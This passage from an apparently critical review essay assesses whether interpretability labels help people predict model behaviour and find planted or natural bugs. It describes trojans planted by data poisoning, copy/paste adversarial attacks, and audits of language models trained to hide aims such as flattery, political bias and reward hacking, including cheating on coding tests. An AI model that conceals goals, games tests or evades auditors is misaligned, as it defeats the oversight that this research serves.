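| Anti-German focus | Summariser | More | 0.89 | +0.41 |
| Imperial roleplay | Grouped features | More | 0.83 | +0.35 |
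| Ultimatums | Grouped features | More | 0.80 | +0.32 |
| Coalition building | Grouped features | More | 0.75 | +0.27 |
| Game-theoretic reasoning | Grouped features | More | 0.71 | +0.23 |
| Military strength assertion | Grouped features | More | 0.62 | +0.15 |
| Machiavellian self-reflection | Grouped features | More | 0.60 | +0.12 |
| Reciprocal exchange | Grouped features | More | 0.46 | −0.02 |
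| Formal non-aggression pacts | Grouped features | More | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Diplomatic aggression | Summariser | More | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Corrupted text output | Grouped features | More | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Tool and environment errors | Grouped features | Less | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| Diplomatic deception | Summariser | More | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| Risk tolerance | Summariser | More | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Early elimination | Summariser | Less | 0.20 | −0.28 |
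| Foreign language diplomacy | Grouped features | More | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Tool friction | Summariser | Less | 0.00 | −0.48 |

The average uplift in accuracy across all 18 hypotheses was less than one percentage point. The 12 grouped features averaged a gain of 9 points, while the summariser's six hypotheses averaged a loss of 17. Seven of the 12 grouped features raised accuracy, but only one of the summariser's hypotheses did.

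These figures are based on very few answers. Yan and colleagues collected 277 responses, or about 15 per hypothesis, but some of those must have been given without a hypothesis. The 32 people each answered at most five questions with a hypothesis, which makes at most 160 such answers, or roughly eight per hypothesis. With eight answers, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 35 points either way.

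With so few answers, McNemar's test could hardly detect even a perfect hypothesis. The exact test gives p below 0.05 only if at least six answers change between right and wrong, all in the same direction. People were right about 48% of the time without a hypothesis, so a perfect one would correct about four of eight answers, giving p = 0.125. Even with 15 answers per hypothesis, the test would detect only gains of about 40 percentage points or more. Yan and colleagues report no p-values for individual hypotheses in this study.

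The uplift figures also seem to share a single baseline. Subtracting uplift from accuracy gives 0.47 or 0.48 in every row, although the paper's formula compares accuracy with each hypothesis to accuracy on the same pairs without it. If the five pairs for "ultimatums" were easy, people might have scored the same 80% without help, and the true uplift would be zero.

Still, luck probably doesn't explain the whole range. If every hypothesis were useless and had eight answers, the standard deviation of the accuracies would be about 18 points, but it was actually 29. So some hypotheses probably helped or misled people, unless the extra spread arose because some pairs were easier than others. The study's data can't be used to reliably identify which hypotheses had an effect.

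All three hypotheses about behaviours that become rarer scored 25% or less. People had to choose the later extract, which for these hypotheses was the one without the behaviour. A reader who understood a label about tool errors but forgot the direction would pick the extract that contained them and be wrong every time. Without these three hypotheses, the average uplift is about +7 points, so a clearer question might have changed the result more than better labels would.

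Yan and colleagues give other reasons for the poor results. In several pairs for "foreign language diplomacy", neither extract contained a foreign language. The language models had an uplift of 34 points on the same behaviour. Other behaviours were too subtle for people to notice in a short survey.

### High ratings and low uplift

The volunteers did worst with the summariser's hypotheses, which the experts rated highest. This is partly because each extract showed only 250 tokens of a transcript of about 50,000, or about half a percent of a game. "Susceptibility to elimination in the first few game years" could be a useful hypothesis for a developer who can read whole games, but it is almost impossible to apply to such a short extract.

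This defence is reasonable for the helpfulness ratings, since the experts were asked whether a hypothesis was worth exploring. It works less well for the interpretability ratings, for which the experts judged whether a person could easily apply the hypothesis to new examples, a task close to what the volunteers had to do. The summariser's hypotheses scored 0.86 for interpretability. The experts knew the game and the training environment well, so they may have overestimated how easily other people could apply the hypotheses.

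Yan and colleagues conclude that features that seem helpful "may be worse than useless to humans". The negative uplifts are consistent with this, but the conclusion is strong for evidence with only about eight answers per hypothesis and possible confusion about direction. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that an expert's approval of a label does not show that other people can use it.

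The hypotheses may have other uses. When Yan and colleagues put ten of the behaviours, with examples, into the instructions of an untrained agent, its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report p = 0.006 for ten games per condition, but their averages and spreads give about 0.06 for ten games and 0.006 only for 20. The examples could also have helped the agent without the labels.

### Seeing a chatbot's traits before using it

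In Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn's *Neural Transparency* (2025), the labels were names of personality traits. Eighty people, who needed no technical background, each wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for an emotional support chatbot. Then 42 of them saw a circular chart of how strongly their prompt activated traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

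The usual order of labelling is reversed here. The researchers chose eight pairs of opposite traits first, then looked for a direction in the model's activations to match each pair. They had the model, Llama 3.2 3B, answer questions under instructions to show a trait or its opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction b. The score for a new prompt depends on how far its activations a, taken at the last token, point that way:

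s = a·b / |b|

The researchers then rescaled the scores so that people could compare traits.

The researchers tested whether the scores fitted the trait names by having Claude write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. Some of the chart's labels therefore fitted their directions well, and at least one fitted poorly.

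Both groups predicted the traits before anyone saw the chart, so the study measured how well people predict the scores without help, not whether the chart improved predictions. Their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits that could be analysed (0.68 for empathy), but were too high or too low on average for 11 of them. People expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed.

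It is unclear whether people misjudged their chatbots or only used the scale differently. A person who predicts 8 out of 10 for empathy is judging against her own idea of a very empathetic chatbot, while the rescaled score is measured against the most extreme prompts that Claude wrote. The scores also measure activations, and Karny and colleagues did not check them against what the participants' chatbots went on to write, so someone whose prediction differed from the score could have been right about the chatbot's behaviour.

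The evidence that the chart raised trust in the chatbot is weak. After ten minutes of chatting, people who had seen the chart reported more trust, 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.042), but this was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance. The chart group had also started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups.

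The chart had no detectable effect on how confident people felt about predicting unintended behaviour, how often they revised their prompts, or which traits their final chatbots had. Yet people rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and mostly wanted to use it again. If the chart raises trust without improving predictions, it could do harm, because people might rely on a chatbot they understand no better than before.

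One participant's comment suggests that the chart can sometimes help. She had asked for honesty, noticed that honesty had little weight in the chart, and then received false information from the chatbot. The researchers could have measured how often this happens by asking both groups, after the chart appeared, to predict the chatbot's replies to particular messages.

### Explaining a prediction that people can already see

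Sharma and colleagues, whose labels for code clusters appeared in an earlier section, also ran a user study of explanations. Their model identifies the programming language of a piece of code. Integrated Gradients, a standard method, finds the token that most influenced the model's answer, but that token alone may explain little. For example, "<" could be a comparison sign or part of "<?", which opens a block of PHP code. The token's cluster can show which it is.

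Three researchers with programming experience saw the code, the token, the model's answer, a word cloud of the cluster, and a language model's explanation of the cluster. They judged whether the token alone indicated the language and whether the cluster helped.

| Judgment | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The token alone is enough | 24.3% |
| The token is not enough, but the cluster helps | 37.0% |
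| Neither is enough | 38.7% |

The raters agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.58 for the question about the token and 0.53 for the question about the cluster. Sharma and colleagues describe the 37.0% as an improvement of 37 percentage points in "human-centric explainability".

This figure measures plausibility, because the raters already knew the model's answer and only judged whether the explanation made sense of it. The language model that wrote the explanations also knew the programming language and was asked whether the cluster helped to predict it. Its explanations can therefore sound convincing even if the cluster had nothing to do with the model's answer.

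Hiding the model's answer and asking raters to predict it would have been a better test. People can often recognise a programming language from the code alone, so the test would need to include enough examples that the model gets wrong, as Hase and Bansal's did. The researchers could also have shown another group a random cluster, similar to the uninformative heat maps in the image study, to measure how much of the 37.0% came from the cluster's content.

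## Do labels help people find bugs?

In the prediction studies, researchers had already chosen the behaviour that people had to predict. Someone looking for a bug starts without a chosen behaviour, may have thousands of labelled features to search, and can't be sure that the network has a bug at all.

A bug may be a spurious cue, something in the input that accompanied the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A bug may also be a trojan, a wrong answer that someone has trained the network to give whenever the input contains a particular trigger. In a language model, it may be a hidden aim, such as favouring one country's interests, that the model doesn't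 admit to when asked.

### Planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real network, so it can be hard to tell whether a fault someone reports is real, and impossible to count the ones they missed. Researchers therefore plant faults. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group, so that a network trained on them would rely on the tag. To check that it did, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these moved to the tagged group. They counted a network as normal only if fewer than 10% moved for every cue they tested.

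Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. Researchers also tend to choose triggers that people can recognise and name, which suits text labels, and participants usually know there is one fault to look for. A natural fault may be weak, have several causes, or involve something that has no name.

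The strongest evidence comes from studies that give some people an explanation and others a baseline, then count each group's correct answers. Team exercises show what skilled people can do with many tools at once, and demonstrations by a method's inventors show that it has worked at least once. None of the controlled studies below compared people who had ordinary feature labels with people who didn't, so they provide only indirect evidence about labels.

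### Twelve triggers and a thousand people

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by altering a small part of its training data. To make forks a trigger, for example, they took photographs that happened to contain a fork and relabelled them as cicadas. They needed to relabel only about one training image in 1,500.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers work |
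|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji turns any image into "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Object in the scene | A fork turns any image into "cicada" | 31–43% |

Nine methods then generated images meant to show what triggers each of the network's wrong answers. Of the 1,000 participants, 100 saw the images from each method and another 100 saw the images from all nine. For each wrong answer, they chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

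Even with the best method, people chose correctly only 49% of the time. People who saw all the images did best, though not by a significant margin. None of the methods revealed the style triggers. The rates would probably have been lower without the list of options, since a person may recognise a fork in a blurry image only after reading the word "fork".

Participants saw no text labels, but one result is relevant to them. Two of the nine methods produced pictures of what neurons inside the network respond to, and these helped people less than pictures of what the network's final output responds to. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern across many neurons, and that the neurons they pictured also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger. Feature labels would have the same two problems, though the first might be smaller for SAE features, which are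 meant to capture such a pattern in one unit.

The way the researchers chose the neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary test images and kept the ten that most raised the score for the wrong answer. But a neuron that fires only on the trigger has zero activation on images without it, so doubling has no effect. Someone who chooses which features to read by their effect on ordinary inputs could miss the faulty one for the same reason, however good its label is.

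### Captions instead of pictures

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that reused these trojans. Entrants had to produce ten images or captions per trojan, and crowd workers again chose from eight options. One entry, TextCAVs, used only text.

TextCAVs starts from words instead of features. A language model lists possible concepts, and a small trained layer converts each word's CLIP embedding into a direction v in the classifier's activations. The program then calculates how much the score f of a class would rise if the activations a moved in that direction:

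sensitivity = v · ∂f/∂a

It does the same for a clean copy of the network and ranks the words by the difference. Suppose that for the class "lawn mower", the word "grass" has a sensitivity of 1.2 in the suspect network and 1.1 in the clean one, while "spoon" has 0.9 and 0.1. "Grass" matters more to the suspect network, but "spoon" ranks first because its difference is 0.8, while the difference for "grass" is only 0.1.

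Yun's team, whose entry generated images, set a new record for helping crowd workers. *TextCAVs* (2024) reports a third-place finish in the competition. Captions were therefore competitive with images but did not win, even though two thirds of the triggers were objects or styles with everyday names such as "donut" and "jellybeans".

In a second challenge, entrants tried to discover four secret triggers by any method they liked. The entrants using TextCAVs and those using Yun's method found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Two other entries found three each, and the last found one. This is encouraging for text-based methods, but the guesses came from people who knew their own methods well. The TextCAVs entrants also had the clean network for comparison, which someone checking a network for natural faults may not have. If that person has an earlier version of the network,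 they could still use TextCAVs to see what has changed.

### Cues that people know about and cues they don't

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help when people don't know what to look for. Their 200 participants examined a dog-breed classifier and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend it for use. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw heat maps, influential training images, scores for named concepts, or, as a control, only the classifier's predictions.

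None of the explanations helped people detect a cue they did not already know about. When people did know about the cue, only the named concepts helped, and only if the cue was easy to see. The scores for these concepts come from TCAV, which TextCAVs adapts. A person chooses a concept, such as "stripes", collects example images of it, and gets a score for how much the network relies on the concept.

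This approach can only test concepts that are on the list. A person will test for "tag" only if she already suspects a hospital tag. SAE features could in principle do better, because training finds the features before they are labeled. Someone who had never thought of tags could start to suspect them after seeing a feature labeled "hospital tag".

Finding features automatically is not enough by itself, though. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested whether people could use automatically discovered concepts to work out which attributes a classifier relied on. They had trouble interpreting the concepts and could not identify the relevant attributes. Neither the concepts nor a second method, which shows how an image would have to change to alter the prediction, did significantly better than a simple baseline that used only the model's outputs. The images were artificial,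 and good text labels might have made the concepts easier to interpret, but a study of labels would need a similar baseline.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps can cause false alarms by making a normal network look as if it relies on a spurious cue. Labels could easily do the same, since a feature labelled "snow" may fire on photographs of wolves without affecting the classifier's answer.

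### Naming a group of errors

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), the most informative study of natural faults, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues asked people to write the labels themselves. They first trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, then searched for groups of similar photographs in which the network often missed the object. Describing one of these groups is much like labelling a cluster of activations, although the groups are not features of the network.

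Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. For each group, they described where they thought the network performed badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photographs that matched the description. The baseline was a random set of photographs in which the network had missed the object. The students didn't know which program had produced which group.

The researchers then looked for new photographs that matched each description and calculated

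gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those that match the description

A description counted as correct if the network's success rate on the objects it described was more than 20 percentage points lower than its rate on all objects of that type. For example, if the network finds 70% of all giraffes but only 45% of giraffes behind fences, the gap is 25 points, so "giraffes behind fences" is correct.

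| Photographs came from | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, since its advantage over the random errors was the only statistically significant difference in correctness. PlaneSpot's smaller advantage could be due to chance. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers could not find enough matching photographs to test the rest. Three students described each group, so each percentage is based on only 20 groups, and a few easy groups could have moved the results by more than the reported margins suggest.

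How well a description fitted the photographs barely predicted whether it was correct. The students' descriptions fitted PlaneSpot's and Domino's groups equally well, but more of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two programs.

This happens because the programs look for errors. Suppose the network finds 70% of giraffes whether or not there is a fence. It will miss about 30 of 100 giraffes photographed behind fences, and a program that searches for similar-looking errors may return 20 of those photographs. A student who writes "giraffes behind fences" describes all 20 accurately but is wrong about the network, because fences don't make it miss more giraffes.

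An automated label based on only those 20 photographs would have the same weakness, but it would still pass an exemplar rating. The remedy is to test the label on new photographs that match it, including ones the network gets right. Several students asked to see more photographs, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check her description.

The students also disagreed about what they saw. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of PlaneSpot's and Domino's groups, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. A single label, whether a person or a model writes it, would hide that disagreement. Showing several candidate labels might be better for finding bugs, provided someone then tests them.

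Domino's success is evidence for sorting errors into groups, but the study can't show whether ready-made labels would have saved time or led to more correct answers, because the students all saw photographs and wrote their own descriptions.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

In a team exercise, people choose their own methods and can combine them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an aim related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the aim without being told what it was.

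This is good evidence that people can uncover a planted aim that a model conceals, but weak evidence about any single tool, because each team produces only one result. If one of four teams had no feature labels and only one team failed, the team without labels would be the one to fail a quarter of the time even if labels made no difference. That team might also differ from the others in skill, time or access to the training data.

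A successful team's own account also may not show whether it needed the labels. Some of the methods that Marks and colleagues used don't require labels, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or having it continue plain text outside the chat format. Both can reveal information that stays hidden when the model answers as an assistant. A team that used these methods alongside SAE labels would have trouble saying whether it could have succeeded without the labels, and it can't repeat the search to find out because it now knows the answer.

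A better design would use many planted aims and give each team labels for half of them. This would take a lot of time from skilled people, and no audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared people with and without feature labels in this way. Volunteers in Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy study worked both with and without hypotheses, but their task was to tell early training from late training, not to find a fault.

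### When a language model does the searching

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model, which can start each search without remembering the last one. They made 56 faulty versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

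The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one extra tool. It searched each model 16 times with each tool and ended each search with ten guesses. A search succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten described the hidden behaviour, so wrong guesses were not penalised.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of searches. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of faulty model. The best tools relied only on the model's text. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the responses, which raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

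The comparison somewhat favours the prompting tools. The SAE tool reported the features that were active on 50 general prompts, whereas the second language model could write prompts to test whatever the investigator currently suspected. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. If none of the 50 prompts mentions such a researcher, the relevant features may never fire, and the investigator won't see their labels. None of the tools that look inside the model helped with this behaviour.

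SAE features did seem to help with another behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one of the easier models, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 searches with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE features. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. If SAE features had no effect, a gain this large would occur about once in 130 comparisons, so one such gain among 56 models would not be very surprising. But luck is a less likely explanation because the features clearly concern the right subject. With each of three other tools, the investigator found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 searches on the same model.

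A relevant label did not always lead to the right guess. Another faulty model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human programmer might have used that clue better. But a person would tire of reading long lists of labels, which the researchers had to filter heavily even for a language model.

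### Mistakes that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd model behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said that a short function, randomNum(max, min), returns values from 2 to 9 when called as randomNum(10, 2). It actually returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the misleading names were probably the cause.

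The researchers built a test from many such cases. A language model read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also request the 15 most active SAE features at chosen tokens, each with an automated label.

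The labels did not improve predictions by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two newer tools that describe activations in free text did not help either. The predictors did use the tools, which sometimes led them to the right answer and about as often misled them or left out what they needed. Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the descriptions cover the cause and the behaviour separately but almost never connect them. In the example, labels such as "numeric ranges" and "function parameters" could both be correct without suggesting that one had led to a mistake about the other.

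Karvonen and colleagues say all three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, although *AuditBench* found only occasional benefits from SAE features. Success on planted faults may therefore not carry over to natural ones. But the tasks also differ, because an auditor needs a hint about where to look, which a label can provide, while a predictor already knows where to look and has to work out what causes what. The researchers also barred the predictors from running the edit, which is how a person with access to the model would normally find out.

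### Faults found with labels in hand

The remaining evidence comes from demonstrations, in which researchers use labels or features to find a bug and report it. A demonstration can show that a label led to a real bug, but not that people find more bugs with labels than without them.

For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers helped sort the visual features that image classifiers use into core features, which belong to the object, and spurious ones, which don't. A text label doesn't make this distinction. "Snow" may describe a feature perfectly, but using that feature to identify a husky is a fault, while using it to identify a ski probably isn't. Crowd workers can make this judgment for dogs, but judging a mark on an X-ray would take a doctor.

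Labels can also suggest ways to fool a classifier. In a copy/paste attack, a person pastes a picture of one thing into a photograph of another to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. Hernandez and colleagues, who built the automated labeller MILAN, described three such attacks, each on a single photograph. Casper and colleagues later wrote a program that, without labels or human help, reproduced all nine successful attacks they knew of on ImageNet classifiers, including these three. The program generates an artificial patch that fools the classifier, then searches about 265,000 natural image patches for ones that produce similar activations.

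The program usually found the same kinds of objects as the people had. So the labels weren't needed to find these bugs, at least once someone had specified which wrong answer to look for. Choosing that answer may be harder, and labels might help with it.

Casper and colleagues compared an automated label with a person's for describing what the patches found by the program have in common. An image-captioning model described each patch, and ChatGPT summarised the captions. This worked for cats, which made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons. It mostly failed for black-and-white birds, which the classifier confused with killer whales, because the summary named the objects but left out the colouring that mattered. Someone relying on that label would test birds in general and might conclude that there was no bug. The researchers judged a person clearly better at the task, but they tested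 only five sets of images, and both models are now years out of date.

MAIA, the agent that tests its labels with experiments, has also searched for faults in classifiers. In one case, it looked for ImageNet classes in which a classifier is biased towards one subset of the members. In another, described by Atkinson and Feucht, it examined a classifier trained on Spawrious, a collection of dog photographs in which breeds are correlated with particular backgrounds. MAIA picked out neurons that respond to a single breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only these neurons did better on the test photographs than one using all of them. This result is stronger than most demonstrations because the improvement confirms that MAIA chose useful neurons. But MAIA both labelled and chose the neurons, so nobody knows whether a person who read the labels would have chosen equally useful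 ones.

A plausible label can also suggest the wrong explanation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests small classifiers, called probes, that take SAE features as input. The researchers used automated labels to look for spurious features and dataset errors. They suspected that spurious features made the probes do badly on new kinds of data, so they had OpenAI's o1 rank the features by how spurious their labels made them look, then tested probes without the ones ranked most spurious. They concluded that spurious features were not the main cause.

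Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini built SAEfarer, a tool for this kind of search, and watched people use it (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). SAEfarer ranks SAE features by how often a chosen error occurs in the articles where they fire. For instance, a user can choose the error of classifying "Sci/Tech" articles as "Business". If a feature fires in 40 articles and the classifier makes this mistake on ten of them, the feature scores 25%. The ranking shows only that the feature and the error occur together, as the researchers acknowledge, so it could mislead people in the same way as the groups of giraffes.

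Five PhD students who worked on interpretability each spent 30 minutes using a tool to explore a classifier of news articles. They saw example snippets for each feature, not written labels, and could type in their own text to see whether the feature fired. The researchers wanted to find out how usable the tool was, so they planted no faults and had no comparison group. The students rated the tool 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

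Some of the students found features with high error rates but could not tell from a short snippet whether the classifier or the article's official category was wrong. They wanted to read the whole article. A text label would not have helped them decide, and reading one instead of the snippets could have made things worse.
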